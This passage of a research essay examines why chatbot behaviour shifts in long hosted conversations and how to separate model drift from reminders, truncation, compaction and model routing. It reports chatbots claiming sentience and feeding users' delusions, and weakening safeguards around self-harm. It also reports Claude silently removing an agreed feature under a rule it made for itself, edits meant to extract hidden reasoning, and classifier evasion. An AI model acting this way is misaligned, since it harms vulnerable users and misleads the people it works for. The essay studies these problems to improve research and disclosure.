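Here too, most of the change comes early. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests, about 65% on the first follow-up and 68.6% on the second. The scoring may exaggerate the fall, because the judge didn't see evidence that the model had gathered for earlier requests.

### What a real session carries with it

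These experiments show that a model can change its manner and lose accuracy when the only change to its input is more conversation. They rule out other explanations, such as a missing persona prompt like the one Fraile Navarro discovered. They can't establish the rate of drift in Claude.ai or ChatGPT, where the model also receives a long system prompt, saved memories and reminders. Lu and colleagues left these out on purpose and also used simulated users.

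ContextEcho comes closer to real use, but its inputs still contain the effects of a harness. The researchers knew exactly what text they sent to each model, but they did not write it. The harness, Claude Code or Codex, had already formatted the tool results and compacted the earlier turns.

The transcript also reflects the manner of the model that wrote it. The 23-model comparison used a session with Claude, so GPT-5-mini and the others were reading Claude's replies instead of their own. Ding and colleagues describe this as a transfer of register, and they have not tested how far each of the 23 models drifts in a session that it wrote itself. However, the setup is realistic for a hosted chat that switches models partway through, and the comparison supports the idea that a new model may adopt some of the old one's manner.

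On the same model, sessions from Claude Code produced about twice as much drift as sessions from Codex. The difference is too large to put down to chance, but it could come from the harness, the models that wrote the replies, or the people and their work, which probably also differed between the two groups. Donated sessions can't isolate the effect of the harness, because that would require running the same tasks with the same model in both programs.

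## Why findings from hosted chats are hard to attribute

A researcher running an open-weight model can hold everything fixed except the conversation. In a hosted chat, the software may also change what the model reads as the conversation grows, and someone who sees only the screen can't tell whether the conversation itself or the software's changes altered the replies.

### Why length doesn't separate the causes

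The argument has five steps:

1. The user of a hosted assistant sees the transcript and the replies but not the model input, and can't always be sure which model answered.
2. A late reply can differ from an early one because the model responds differently to a longer conversation, because the harness altered the model's input, or because another model is answering.
3. Each of these becomes more likely as the chat grows.
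4. A change that appears only in long chats is therefore consistent with all of them.
5. Collecting more chats of the same kind doesn't help, because the same causes occur together in those chats too.

The third step holds for several reasons. Drift can occur only once there is some conversation for the model to respond to. Anthropic sends one of its reminders because a chat has become long. Truncation and compaction begin when the history reaches a set size. Each new message is another point at which a classifier may add a reminder or switch the model.

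Let Δ be the change in how often some behaviour occurs between early and late replies. It has two parts:

Δ = d + g.

Here d is the change the model would have shown if the harness had passed on the whole conversation unaltered, and g is the difference the harness made. The researcher observes only Δ.

Sometimes a company publishes a figure that limits g. If the harness affected a share f of the late replies, g must lie between −f and f, so d must lie between Δ − f and Δ + f. Anthropic's estimate that safeguards switch models in less than 5% of Fable sessions would limit the effect of those switches to 5 percentage points in typical chats, though long chats probably have more of them. Anthropic gives no such figure for reminders or compaction in the Claude app. If the harness could have affected every late reply, f is 1 and the range excludes almost no possible value of d.

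The speed of a change is not a reliable sign of whether the software or the model caused it. In ContextEcho, most of the model's drift appeared within the first 25 messages, and when truncation removes a request about style, the requested style can fade over many replies.

### Which causes could produce which changes

| What the user sees | The model alone | A reminder | Truncation | Compaction | Another model or system prompt |
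|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden coldness | The user's messages turn technical, and the model returns to its default manner | It tells the model to stop praising and look for flaws | The request for a warm tone drops out | The summary omits the tone | A more cautious model answers |
| A forgotten instruction | The instruction loses influence as more text follows it | A newer instruction conflicts with it | The message containing it drops out | The summary omits it | The new model gives it less weight |
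| A lost persona | The model slips back to its default character or copies the user's | It tells the model to step out of a role | The description of the persona drops out | The summary covers the task but not the character | The harness stops sending the persona prompt |
| Repetition | The model copies the pattern of its earlier replies | It prompts the same warning on every turn | The model can't see that it has already answered | The summary lists finished work as unfinished | The new model lacks the old one's reasoning |
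| More agreement with the user | The model picks up the user's views | It stops appearing after a few turns | The request for blunt criticism drops out | The summary presents the user's claim as fact | A more agreeable model answers |

How likely each possibility is depends on the chat. Twenty short messages won't fill a window of 200,000 tokens, so truncation is unlikely to explain a change at the twentieth. The table also leaves out rarer faults, such as the Claude Code bug that caused repetition by removing only the model's reasoning.

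One cause can also set off another. Suppose a model gradually becomes more encouraging about a user's theory of physics, and the user's messages become wilder in response. A classifier flags the messages, the harness adds a reminder, and the next reply is cold. The reminder made the reply cold, but the harness added it only because the model had drifted.

### Two invented examples

In both of these invented examples, a researcher compares 1,000 early replies with 1,000 late ones, each from a different chat, and counts how many depart from the assistant's persona.

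One assistant is a tutor with a candid persona that seldom gives praise. Early in a chat, 10% of its replies depart from the persona. Without a reminder, the model would drift towards flattery, and 40% of its late replies would depart from the persona. But the harness inserts a reminder not to flatter, which lowers the late figure to 15%. A researcher who doesn't know about the reminder reports that the model drifts by 5 percentage points instead of 30.

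The other assistant is a companion with a warm persona that gives a lot of compliments. Its model doesn't drift. When the harness adds the same reminder not to flatter, the companion becomes reserved, and departures rise from 10% to 35%. The researcher wrongly attributes the 25-point increase to model drift.

| | Invented tutor | Invented companion |
|---|---|---|
| Departures in early replies | 10% | 10% |
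| Departures in late replies, without the reminder | 40% | 10% |
| Departures in late replies, with the reminder | 15% | 35% |
| Actual drift (d) | 30 points | 0 points |
| Effect of the reminder (g) | −25 points | 25 points |
| Drift the researcher reports (Δ) | 5 points | 25 points |

The large samples make both mistakes look like reliable findings. The usual 95% margin of error is about 3 points for the tutor and 3.5 for the companion. Collecting more chats would narrow these margins but leave the estimates wrong.

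Each mistake would lead to a bad decision. Another company might choose the tutor's model because it seems stable, use it without the reminder, and find that 40% of late replies depart from the persona. The companion's developer might spend months retraining a model when editing one reminder would have been enough.

Even if the reminder is identical in both products, it hides drift in the tutor and looks like drift in the companion because their personas differ. A correction worked out for one product could therefore make the estimate for another even less accurate.

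### Chat logs from people with delusions

Evidence from real long chats includes *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study of 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the chats whose model the team could identify were with GPT-4o. The team defined 28 types of message and used a Gemini model to label the logs. The model's labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time.

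The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. Moore and colleagues suggest that these topics may promote heavy use or result from it, and that safeguards "may degrade in multi-turn settings".

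The finding about length is weak evidence for the suggestion about safeguards. The analysis used a message's content to predict how much of the conversation remained, adjusting for the message's position. If people who fall in love with a chatbot talk to it for longer, the result would be the same even if the safeguards were equally weak throughout. The team describes its findings as correlations and calls for research that can establish causes.

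In the longest chats, the harness must have shortened the model's input. One conversation had 5,067 messages. Even at 50 tokens each, that comes to about 250,000 tokens, nearly twice the largest window OpenAI listed for ChatGPT's Instant models in June 2026. By the end, the model was probably reading only a fraction of the conversation, or a condensed version. If it went along with a belief that it had questioned a thousand messages earlier, it may have drifted, or the objection may no longer have been in its input.

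The model may also have changed. For nine participants, the team could not tell which model they had used, and one participant's messages spanned 1,006 days.

Some participants tried to solve the attribution problem themselves, inventing rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next and to check that it was still the same one. Many feared that someone would erase it. Based on the logs, the researchers thought such ideas fed delusions about AI developers, including one user's belief that OpenAI was committing genocide. A familiar character can disappear simply because a new session starts or the context window fills up, but a user who believes the character is a person could see this as an attack.

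### The same logs without the app

Many of the same researchers later replayed parts of these logs outside the app. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users, mostly about 20 messages long. At each user message, they gave a model the original conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. They then discarded the reply and continued from the original text, so every model was given the same conversation.

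GPT-4o behaved much better in the replay than the chatbots had in the original chats:

| Share of replies showing the behaviour | Original chats | GPT-4o in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Romantic or close personal relationship | 67.0% | 36.0% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% |

The comparison doesn't show that the ChatGPT app made GPT-4o worse, because the team selected these conversations for their harmful original replies. A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so a second attempt would probably have looked better even in the same app on the same day. The original replies also came from a mixture of models. GPT-4o wrote 64% of them, and the model behind another 26% is unknown.

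Moore and colleagues give selection as one reason to expect the gap, and add that the original chats may have included system prompts, memories, further context or a different version of the model. It isn't possible to tell from the data how much each of these contributed. Selection probably explains much of the gap, because Kirgis and colleagues, who did not choose conversations by how badly they had gone, found the opposite for GPT-4o, which behaved worse through the API than in the app.

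A separate test in *DelusionEval* gives clearer evidence about length. When the team put another 350 messages from the original conversation before the excerpt, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The model might just have been imitating bad replies in the earlier messages, so the team also estimated the effect of length while controlling for how often the behaviour had already occurred. Every 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional content by about 4 percentage points and the rate of relationship talk by about 6. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy.

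No app was adding reminders, shortening the history or switching models during these tests, so the increase came from the conversation itself. But the conversation includes replies written in the original app, which may reflect whatever the app had done.

### OpenAI's statement on long conversations

OpenAI has attributed failures in long chats to the model. In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), the company said its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" over a long one. In its example, ChatGPT refers someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent but, many messages later, gives an answer its safeguards should have prevented.

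This explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's because OpenAI can read what its models received. But the company's statement included no rates, conversation lengths or comparisons. OpenAI also hedged the explanation with "may" and used a hypothetical example.

In the same statement, OpenAI says that classifiers check ChatGPT's replies and block those that go against its safety training, but admits that they sometimes underestimate how serious the content is. A harmful reply reaches the user only if the model writes it and the classifier fails to block it. A user who sees such replies only late in a chat can't tell whether the model had become worse or the classifier had missed something it usually catches.

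Truncation could also produce OpenAI's example. If the message about suicide has dropped out of the model's input, a later question about the dose of a common medicine may look harmless. The missing message would then explain the model's response, even if its training still worked as well as before.

Kirgis and colleagues tested the app and found a pattern similar to OpenAI's example. ChatGPT-4o's referrals to outside help peaked at the fourth of 20 turns and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's rose until near the end. Twenty turns are probably too few to cause truncation, and the researchers used temporary chats so that earlier conversations would not affect the results.

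Routing is harder to rule out. The study's API tests ran in early October 2025, just after OpenAI confirmed that it was moving sensitive ChatGPT conversations to other models. If the app tests ran around the same time, another model may have written some of the replies credited to ChatGPT-4o. That might help explain why ChatGPT-4o referred people to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. Kirgis and colleagues mention the router and note that researchers cannot test it at scale.

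OpenAI has since reported improvements. In October 2025, according to The Decoder, it said its updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. In May 2026, it said safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

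The May update also combined new training with safety summaries, the notes that carry warnings from one chat to another. The gains within a single conversation probably come mostly from the training, since the summaries are for use across conversations. In tests across several chats, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others, but either change could be responsible.

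### Claude tells people to go to sleep

In the spring of 2026, people noticed that Claude kept telling them to go to bed. In *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) found hundreds of such reports on Reddit. Claude told one user, "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight". Another said it often told them to rest at 8:30 in the morning. The reports don't show how common the behaviour was, because nobody counted the long chats in which Claude never mentioned sleep.

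People offered at least five explanations:

| Explanation | Who offered it | Where the cause would be |
|---|---|---|
| A "character tic" to fix in future models | Sam McAllister of Anthropic | The model |
| Phrases learned from human writing about sleep | Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford | The model |
| Hidden instructions in the system prompt | Leo Derikiants of Mind Simulation Lab | The product |
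| A nearly full context window | Derikiants | The model's response to length |
| An attempt to save computing power | Users online | The product |

Quiroz-Gutierrez considers the last one unlikely, since Claude isn't told how much a person has used it. DPA's *Anthropic explains Claude's 'go to bed' messages as quirky AI trait* (2026) also calls the behaviour a quirk, not a built-in feature.

McAllister's comment is the best evidence about the cause, though it was only a short social media post. Anthropic can edit a system prompt or a reminder within days, so a plan to fix the problem in future models suggests that the company traced it to training. But a habit learned in training can still need a trigger, which could be something the product adds.

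Noqta's *Anthropic Explains Why Claude Keeps Telling Users to Go to Sleep* (2026) proposes such a combination, in which the system prompt instructs Claude to look after users' wellbeing, the long-conversation reminder repeats this later, and training gives Claude the same inclination. The article doesn't name the analysis behind this account. The version of the reminder that users extracted has eight passages, and none includes an instruction to suggest sleep or a break, although Anthropic may have changed the wording since. Noqta also says that Claude Code can suggest bedtime without the reminders, which would point to training.

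The DevToolsPicks post *Claude Keeps Telling You to Go to Sleep* says Claude's bedtime messages rarely appear through the API, though it gives no figures. If so, the app's instructions might be responsible. API conversations may also be shorter and more businesslike, which could make such messages rarer whatever the cause.

The same post recommends telling the model in the system prompt never to suggest rest, and says this eliminates the behaviour in products built on the API. Even if this works, it doesn't identify the cause, because an instruction can suppress the behaviour whether it came from training or from another instruction.

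Claude may have gotten the time of day wrong for a separate reason. Anthropic used to say that its apps give Claude the current date at the start of every conversation, and the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 has a placeholder for the date and time. If the harness filled this in only at the start of a chat, and a user began at midnight and came back after breakfast, the model's input would still contain the midnight timestamp. This is only a guess, and it wouldn't explain why Claude brought up sleep at all.

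### What exports and published prompts leave out

An exported chat can contain more than the screen shows. ChatGPT's official export stores each conversation as a branching tree, because editing a message or regenerating a reply creates a new branch. It also includes items marked as hidden from the conversation, usually system messages, tool messages or added context. Moore and colleagues studied one branch of each conversation and left out the hidden items, but noted that these "can influence the visible reply".

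That was reasonable for a study of what people and chatbots said to each other, but anyone looking for causes would want those items back. Exports in the official data format also name the model and give the time of each message, but several participants sent PDFs, which have no timestamps. Even a complete conversation history doesn't show how much of it the model received for any particular reply.

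Published system prompts also have gaps. When Willison compared Anthropic's prompts in September 2026, he found that the Fable 5 prompt included an instruction for Claude to give an abusive user one warning before ending the conversation with the end_conversation tool. The Fable 5.1 prompt doesn't mention the tool. Someone comparing the two might conclude that Anthropic had withdrawn it.

But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, the reply described rules for using it. Under these rules, Claude would end a chat if the user asked and confirmed, or as a last resort after a clear warning and several attempts to redirect an abusive user. According to the reply, the rules were in one of the unpublished blocks that depend on the user's settings. They differ from the old published rules, so the model wasn't just repeating those. If the reply is accurate, two people using the same model on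 the same day can have different instructions because their settings differ.

Even the published part of the prompt can make behaviour change during a chat. Under the Fable 5.1 prompt, once Claude has refused to reproduce song lyrics, it should keep refusing narrower or reworded requests for the rest of the conversation. A user who asks for a single line after such a refusal may find Claude less willing to comply than in a new chat. Claude would be following an instruction that had been there from the start, but the change would look like drift.

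Some interventions add no text to the model's input. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Fable 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, that it would limit the model's effectiveness on some tasks in ways "not visible to the user". *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the methods, which included modifying prompts, steering vectors and a form of fine-tuning. A steering vector changes the model's internal activations while it writes, and fine-tuning changes its weights or adds new ones. Neither would appear in even a perfect record of the model's input. Anthropic apologized after AI researchers objected.

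In November 2026, users again accused Claude of sabotaging their AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research "at serving time" (while the model is in use), but had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills in training. He also said that in some reported cases Claude seemed to have become too attached to rules it had made for itself during long tasks. That explanation puts the cause in the model, but in a task long enough for compaction, a summary could preserve such a rule as if it were one of the user's requirements. Pearl describes a case in which Claude reportedly agreed to add a feature, later removed it under a rule of its own, and didn't tell the user. Outsiders can't tell from such a report whether the rule had passed through a summary.

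Exports and published prompts also omit most of the software's history, and complaints can appear after a fault has ended. On 14 April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that many developers and heavy users thought the Claude models had got worse, ignoring instructions and taking shortcuts. Of the three changes to Claude Code responsible, two had ended by 10 April and the third began on 16 April, so anyone testing on the day of the article would have found none of them in effect. Anthropic could confirm immediately that its API and the servers running its models were unaffected, but users had no way to check this.

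### The case for studying the whole product

The hosted product is the right thing to study when the question is user safety. A person in crisis receives whatever the model, reminders, router and classifiers produce together, and it matters little to them which part failed. Kirgis and colleagues argue that researchers should test chatbots under conditions as close to real use as possible. Their results support this, since relying on API tests alone would have led them to misjudge both models they studied.

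A product study can also reach a sound conclusion without naming a cause. If an app encourages delusions in long conversations, the company responsible should fix it, and regulators can say so without knowing the value of d. The invented tutor does depart from its persona in only 15% of late replies, and the researcher's only mistake is presenting the change as a property of the model.

Drift in the model itself is also a plausible cause of a late change in a hosted chat. *DelusionEval* found that harmful replies became more common as conversations got longer with no app involved, and experiments with open-weight models have found persona changes in conversations that no harness had altered. These results don't show how much of the change in a hosted chat drift caused, because the app may have counteracted the drift or added to it.

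The cause matters when someone wants to fix the fault, predict what the next update will do, or use the same model in another product. Anthropic therefore also tests its models outside the app, running its wellbeing evaluations without Claude's system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies. In one evaluation, a newer model takes over a conversation that an older Claude model has handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 73% and Claude Opus 4.1 36%. Anthropic says this measures whether a model can recover from an earlier model's mistakes, which is different from how well Claude handles a new chat in the app.

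## Tests that separate the model from the product

Anthropic can run its models with or without the app's instructions. Outsiders have less control, and what they can establish depends on whether they have access to the model's weights, an API or only the app.

### Planting facts in a chat

Someone with only the app can find out roughly how far back the model's input reaches by mentioning invented details at known turns and asking for them later:

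1. Make up details that the model couldn't guess, such as a caretaker with a parrot named Ostrellin.
2. Mention a different one every five turns, and never repeat any of them.
3. At the turn under study, ask for one of the details.
4. Edit that question to ask for another detail, and continue through the list.
5. Ask in the same way about some details that never came up, to see how often the model invents an answer.

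Step 4 uses edits because an answer puts the detail back into the recent history. In ChatGPT, editing a message starts a new branch from the same point, so one question doesn't affect the next. Snapshot-then-probe does the same by copying a session.

In the earlier example of a 12,000-token sliding window, the model received only exchanges 21 to 39 with the user's 40th message. It could give the details from turns 25, 30 and 35 but would have to guess those from turn 20 and before. Other causes should leave other patterns:

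| Details the model can give | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All the recent ones, and none before a certain turn | Truncation |
| All the recent ones, and a few earlier ones | Compaction |
| A scattering from the whole chat | The model overlooks text in its input |
| All of them | Nothing is missing, or the app fetched the details from storage |

Summaries can keep facts and lose instructions, so the test should also include an instruction. One that only applies later works best, such as "if I ever mention Lisbon, answer in one sentence", because it doesn't affect the earlier replies and so the model can't infer it from their style. A failure to follow the instruction is harder to interpret than a forgotten fact, because a model can also ignore an instruction that is still in its input.

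The main reason to distrust a correct answer is that Claude may have retrieved it from storage. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) lists the tools available to Claude in the app, including conversation_search and recent_chats, which appear to look through old chats. According to Anthropic, Claude has also read and updated individual memory entries during conversations since July 2026, so the parrot could have been saved as a memory.

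The tester can rule out memory and chat search by turning them off. The stored transcript that Claude can apparently open after a compaction is harder to rule out. Access to it seems to depend on code execution, but so does compaction in the Claude app, so turning code execution off would also disable the compaction being tested. The tester can instead leave code execution on and discard any answer for which the app shows that Claude used a tool.

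### A fresh chat with the same text

A user can also run a test with only the app by pasting the whole conversation into a new chat, with the same model and settings on the same day, and asking the same final question. A second new chat that contains only the final question provides a baseline. If the reply in the old chat is cold and the reply in the new chat with the same text is warm, something other than the visible text probably made the difference. If both replies are cold and the baseline reply is warm, the text may be enough to explain the coldness.

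The comparison narrows down the possible causes, but rarely to one. The pasted conversation arrives as a single user message, so the model's earlier replies appear as quoted text instead of its own turns. The new chat may also restore early messages that the old one had lost, and the pasted text may trigger a classifier just as the original did.

Replies vary, so the tester needs to regenerate the answer many times in each chat. About 30 replies on each side of the comparison give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 40%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% with the same chance takes nearly 700 per side.

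The tester should also record the date, plan, settings, selected model and any label on the reply. To compare apps with APIs, Wang and colleagues asked each question five times, rotated the trials among accounts on the same plan, used a clean browser profile for each trial, and submitted the app and API versions within seconds of each other. The choice of account had no significant effect, although they couldn't rule out hidden experimental groups.

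### Asking the model about hidden text

Asking the model whether it has received hidden instructions is much quicker, and users apparently extracted the long-conversation reminder this way. But a model can make up a plausible reminder from its system prompt, and a reminder that lasts one turn will be gone by the time the user asks about the previous reply.

Models also can't reliably tell who wrote the text in their input. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' own turns that contradicted their usual preferences, such as praise for blockbuster games from a model that consistently chose indie games. When asked whether any of its text had come from someone else, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and raised no false alarms. With more elaborate questioning, it detected 95%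 of the insertions in its reasoning. In coding sessions, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

Those tests concerned the assistant's turns, and a 500-word reminder may be easier to notice. Still, a "no" from the model is very weak evidence that the harness added nothing. A "yes" is stronger evidence if chats on separate accounts produce the same wording and no published prompt contains it. Asking the model why its tone changed is even less useful. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 often notes that it can't introspect reliably.

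### Replaying the transcript through an API

With an API, the tester can begin with the conversation alone and add the app's possible interventions one by one:

1. Choose the API model closest to the one in the app, preferably by a name that includes a release date.
2. Rebuild the messages with their original roles, and stop just before the reply under study.
3. Generate many replies with nothing else in the input.
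4. Add one thing, such as the published system prompt or the extracted reminder, and generate the same number again.
5. Remove it and try the next, such as a truncated history or a summary.
6. Score the replies without knowing which version produced them.

If the bare transcript produces the behaviour as often as the app does, the tester doesn't need to assume that the app added anything. If the behaviour appears only with the reminder, the reminder could have caused it, but the tester still doesn't know whether the app sent one.

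Fraile Navarro followed roughly this order on the Paul incident, replaying the recovered conversation before he varied the persona prompt. He wrote down the sample sizes, predictions and scoring rules before each batch, and kept the predictions that failed. He also released the session records, which are useful because the replies were hard to score. Three models coded the replies using his original categories, and their counts of how many of the 17 agents with the persona prompt had answered as Paul ranged from 6 to 17. They agreed completely under the revised categories, which anyone can now check against the same replies.

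Anthropic used a similar method inside Claude Code in April 2026. It had told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100, and had found no harm in several weeks of tests before release. It found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. A replay can miss an effect in the same way if its questions don't test the behaviour that changed.

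A replay also keeps the earlier replies fixed, so it measures only the effect on the next one. Suppose a reminder at turn 20 made the assistant less warm and the user became curt in response. The transcript up to turn 40 includes both changes, whether or not the tester adds a reminder there. To measure the accumulated effect, the tester has to generate whole conversations with and without the reminder, using a simulated user.

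### A two-by-two design

Adding one thing at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination. A reminder might do little in a short chat and a lot in a long one, so the tester should run all four combinations of history length and reminder. The invented tutor in the previous section supplies three of the rates. Suppose that 6% of its replies depart from the persona when the history is short and the reminder is present:

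| | Short history | Long history |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 10% | 40% |
| Reminder | 6% | 15% |

Let p be the rate, with a first subscript of 1 for a long history and a second subscript of 1 for a reminder. The two main effects and the interaction, in percentage points, are:

Length = ½[(p₁₀ − p₀₀) + (p₁₁ − p₀₁)] = ½(30 + 9) = 19.5

Reminder = ½[(p₀₁ − p₀₀) + (p₁₁ − p₁₀)] = ½(−4 − 25) = −14.5

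Interaction = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) − (p₁₀ − p₀₀) = 9 − 30 = −21

A long history adds 30 points without the reminder and 9 points with it. The average of 19.5 matches neither case, so a paper should report all four rates.

If an app sends the reminder in every long chat and no short ones, outsiders can measure only p₀₀ and p₁₁. These rates differ by 5 points, which is the sum of the two main effects (19.5 − 14.5). The difference equals that sum for any four rates, so separating the effects requires the other two cells, long chats without the reminder and short chats with it.

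Part of the interaction arises because a rate can't fall below zero, so a reminder can't take 25 points off a rate of 10%. Comparing odds avoids this problem. A long history multiplies the odds of a departure by 6 without the reminder and by about 2.8 with it, so the reminder weakens the effect of length on the odds scale too.

With 200 independent replies in each cell, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points for each main effect and 10 for the interaction. Two hundred replies to one conversation would not count as independent here, because they would provide little evidence about other conversations.

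All four cells should end with the same user message so that the replies answer the same question. Keeping only the last few turns is the easiest way to make a short history, but it also removes content, as truncation does, so the comparison would mix the effects of length and lost content. Another version can replace the missing turns with filler of the same length, as Ding and colleagues did.

### Full history against a summary

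To test compaction, the tester sends the same final message after either the full history or a summary of it. The tester should generate several summaries of each history, since a compactor can keep an instruction on one attempt and drop it on the next. If the behaviour changes, the tester should also try a summary with the missing instruction restored. Testing each summary-writing model with each acting model, as Chen did, shows which of the two affects the behaviour more.

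Anthropic lets developers choose the summarising prompt or use their own summariser. If they use their own, any recent turns they keep word for word lose the model's stored reasoning on the newest models. Comparing the summarised history with the full history would then test two changes at once, the summary and the missing reasoning, so the experiment needs another version with the full history but no stored reasoning.

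### What a replay can't copy

The app's instructions may be unavailable. Anthropic publishes only one version of its core prompt, the available wording of the long-conversation reminder comes from users, and nobody outside the company knows which summarising prompt the app uses.

Testers may also be unable to match the app's settings. Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject a request that sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, even if the tester knows the value the app uses. Model retirement also limits testing. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement from its API on 30 November 2026. The 2025 prompt for that model described the long-conversation reminder, and after retirement outsiders can't use the API to replay its chats on the same model.

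A gap between the app and a replay therefore has many possible explanations. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) compares product recommendations from the app and the API, and calls the results "matched differences between audit conditions", not a causal effect of the route. The share of ChatGPT answers that relied on a single type of source was 39.5% in the app and 52.3% through the API. For Gemini, the shares were 32.5% and 4.2%. Even the ranking of models may differ between the app and the API. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 across nine benchmarks, where 1 would mean the same order.

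A replayed model may also depart from replies it didn't write. When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 an invented earlier answer, it returned to its own preference without recognising the insertion in 28% of cases. A replay on a different model might therefore understate drift, because the new model drops the old one's habits. The software that loads the transcript can also interfere. In the same study, a testing tool added tags to GPT-5.2's messages that were visible only in the raw requests. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a clue to authorship, and removing them substantially changed the results.

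### Edited histories and lost reasoning

Anthropic restricts one kind of replay directly. Its API returns a Claude model's reasoning as encrypted thinking blocks, which the developer's program sends back on later turns. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help article, the API now checks whether the system prompt, tools and messages before each block have changed since the model wrote it. For these accounts, a change causes an error:

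| Model | Affected API accounts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | All |
| Claude Fable 5.1, and version 5.5 of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 |

The check is meant to stop people from editing a conversation to make Claude print its hidden reasoning, which they could use to train another model. A conversation also fails the check if someone deletes an early message to imitate truncation.

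The developer can make the request succeed by having the API drop the affected reasoning blocks. This can spoil an experiment, because only the unedited history keeps its reasoning. Any difference in the results could come from the edit or from the missing reasoning, and the Claude Code bug of 2026 showed that missing reasoning alone can make a model forgetful. Removing the blocks from both versions makes the comparison fair, but the results then apply to a model that can't see its earlier reasoning.

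Testers can avoid the edit when they study reminders. They stop the conversation at the turn under study, make two copies, add the reminder to the end of one as a mid-conversation system message, and continue both. The earlier blocks stay valid because nothing before the reminder has changed.

The rules also complicate replication. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*, some models, including Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, can't read their own earlier blocks when the request comes from a different account, unless the two accounts are linked. If a second team reruns the first team's records from an unlinked account, the API drops the blocks without an error, though the team can see what was dropped from a list in the response.

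A transcript copied from the app's screen has no thinking blocks and passes the check. When the transcript is replayed, the model lacks any reasoning that the app had kept.

### Complete logs of another model

When an agent runs on the user's own computer, a logging proxy like Fraile Navarro's can record what the harness sends. With open weights, the researcher can record everything, including the activations, and can also write the reminder and the compactor. The researcher can then run the two-by-two design with no hidden conditions.

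However, if a reminder makes Llama colder, that shows only that reminders can have this effect. Claude may respond more strongly, more weakly or not at all. Open models are perhaps more useful for checking the methods. A researcher can truncate a chat at a known turn, let a colleague see only the screen, and check whether the colleague can use planted facts to identify that turn.

### What a paper should report

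A paper about behaviour in a hosted chat should include:

- the access route, and the date and time of every message
- the plan, the selected model and the model label on each reply
- the settings for memory, chat search, web search, code execution and custom instructions
- any notice about compaction, a usage limit or a change of model
- the approximate length of each conversation in tokens
- how the researchers chose the conversations and how many replies they generated at each point
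- the scoring rules, and whether the scorers knew which condition they were scoring
- for a replay, the complete requests and responses, including any list of dropped thinking blocks

Wang and colleagues set a good example for other studies by dividing the path from prompt to reply into nine layers and stating which ones they controlled, which they tested and which they couldn't observe.

The claim should match the test. "Claude Opus 5 becomes colder in long chats" is a claim about a model. Without a replay, the evidence supports a narrower claim, such as "replies in Claude.ai became colder after about forty turns in November 2026, with Opus 5 selected and reminders not ruled out".

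### What providers could disclose

Providers could settle many of these questions with an event log for each conversation. Whenever the harness inserted a reminder, shortened the history or changed the model, the log would record the turn, the type of event, the number of tokens affected and a version number for any added text, though not necessarily the text itself.

The Claude API already reports cleared tool results and dropped thinking blocks. Since October 2026, Anthropic has also offered a beta feature that lets developers trace their API requests in their own monitoring software. The consumer app gives its users nothing comparable.

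A detailed log would create problems. Someone trying to get malware past a classifier could see which message had triggered it and reword the next attempt. A user in distress might read that the harness had added a mental health reminder and feel accused, as some Claude users did in 2025. A record that ChatGPT had rerouted someone's messages as emotional would also reveal something about that person to anyone with access to the account. Releasing the log after a delay, or only when the user asks for it, would reduce these problems but not remove them.

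Published rates would be easier to provide and would not expose any individual. If Anthropic reported that its reminders appeared in 2% of chats longer than forty turns, those reminders could directly account for at most 2 percentage points of any average change in those chats' late replies. A rate can't explain a particular chat, though, and Anthropic would need to update it whenever it changed its classifiers.

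Kirgis and colleagues ask companies for API models that match the chat app as closely as possible. These would let researchers test the router at scale, but attackers could do the same. The API models that OpenAI offered for this purpose in 2025 behaved differently from the app, so a provider would also have to publish regular comparisons of the two.
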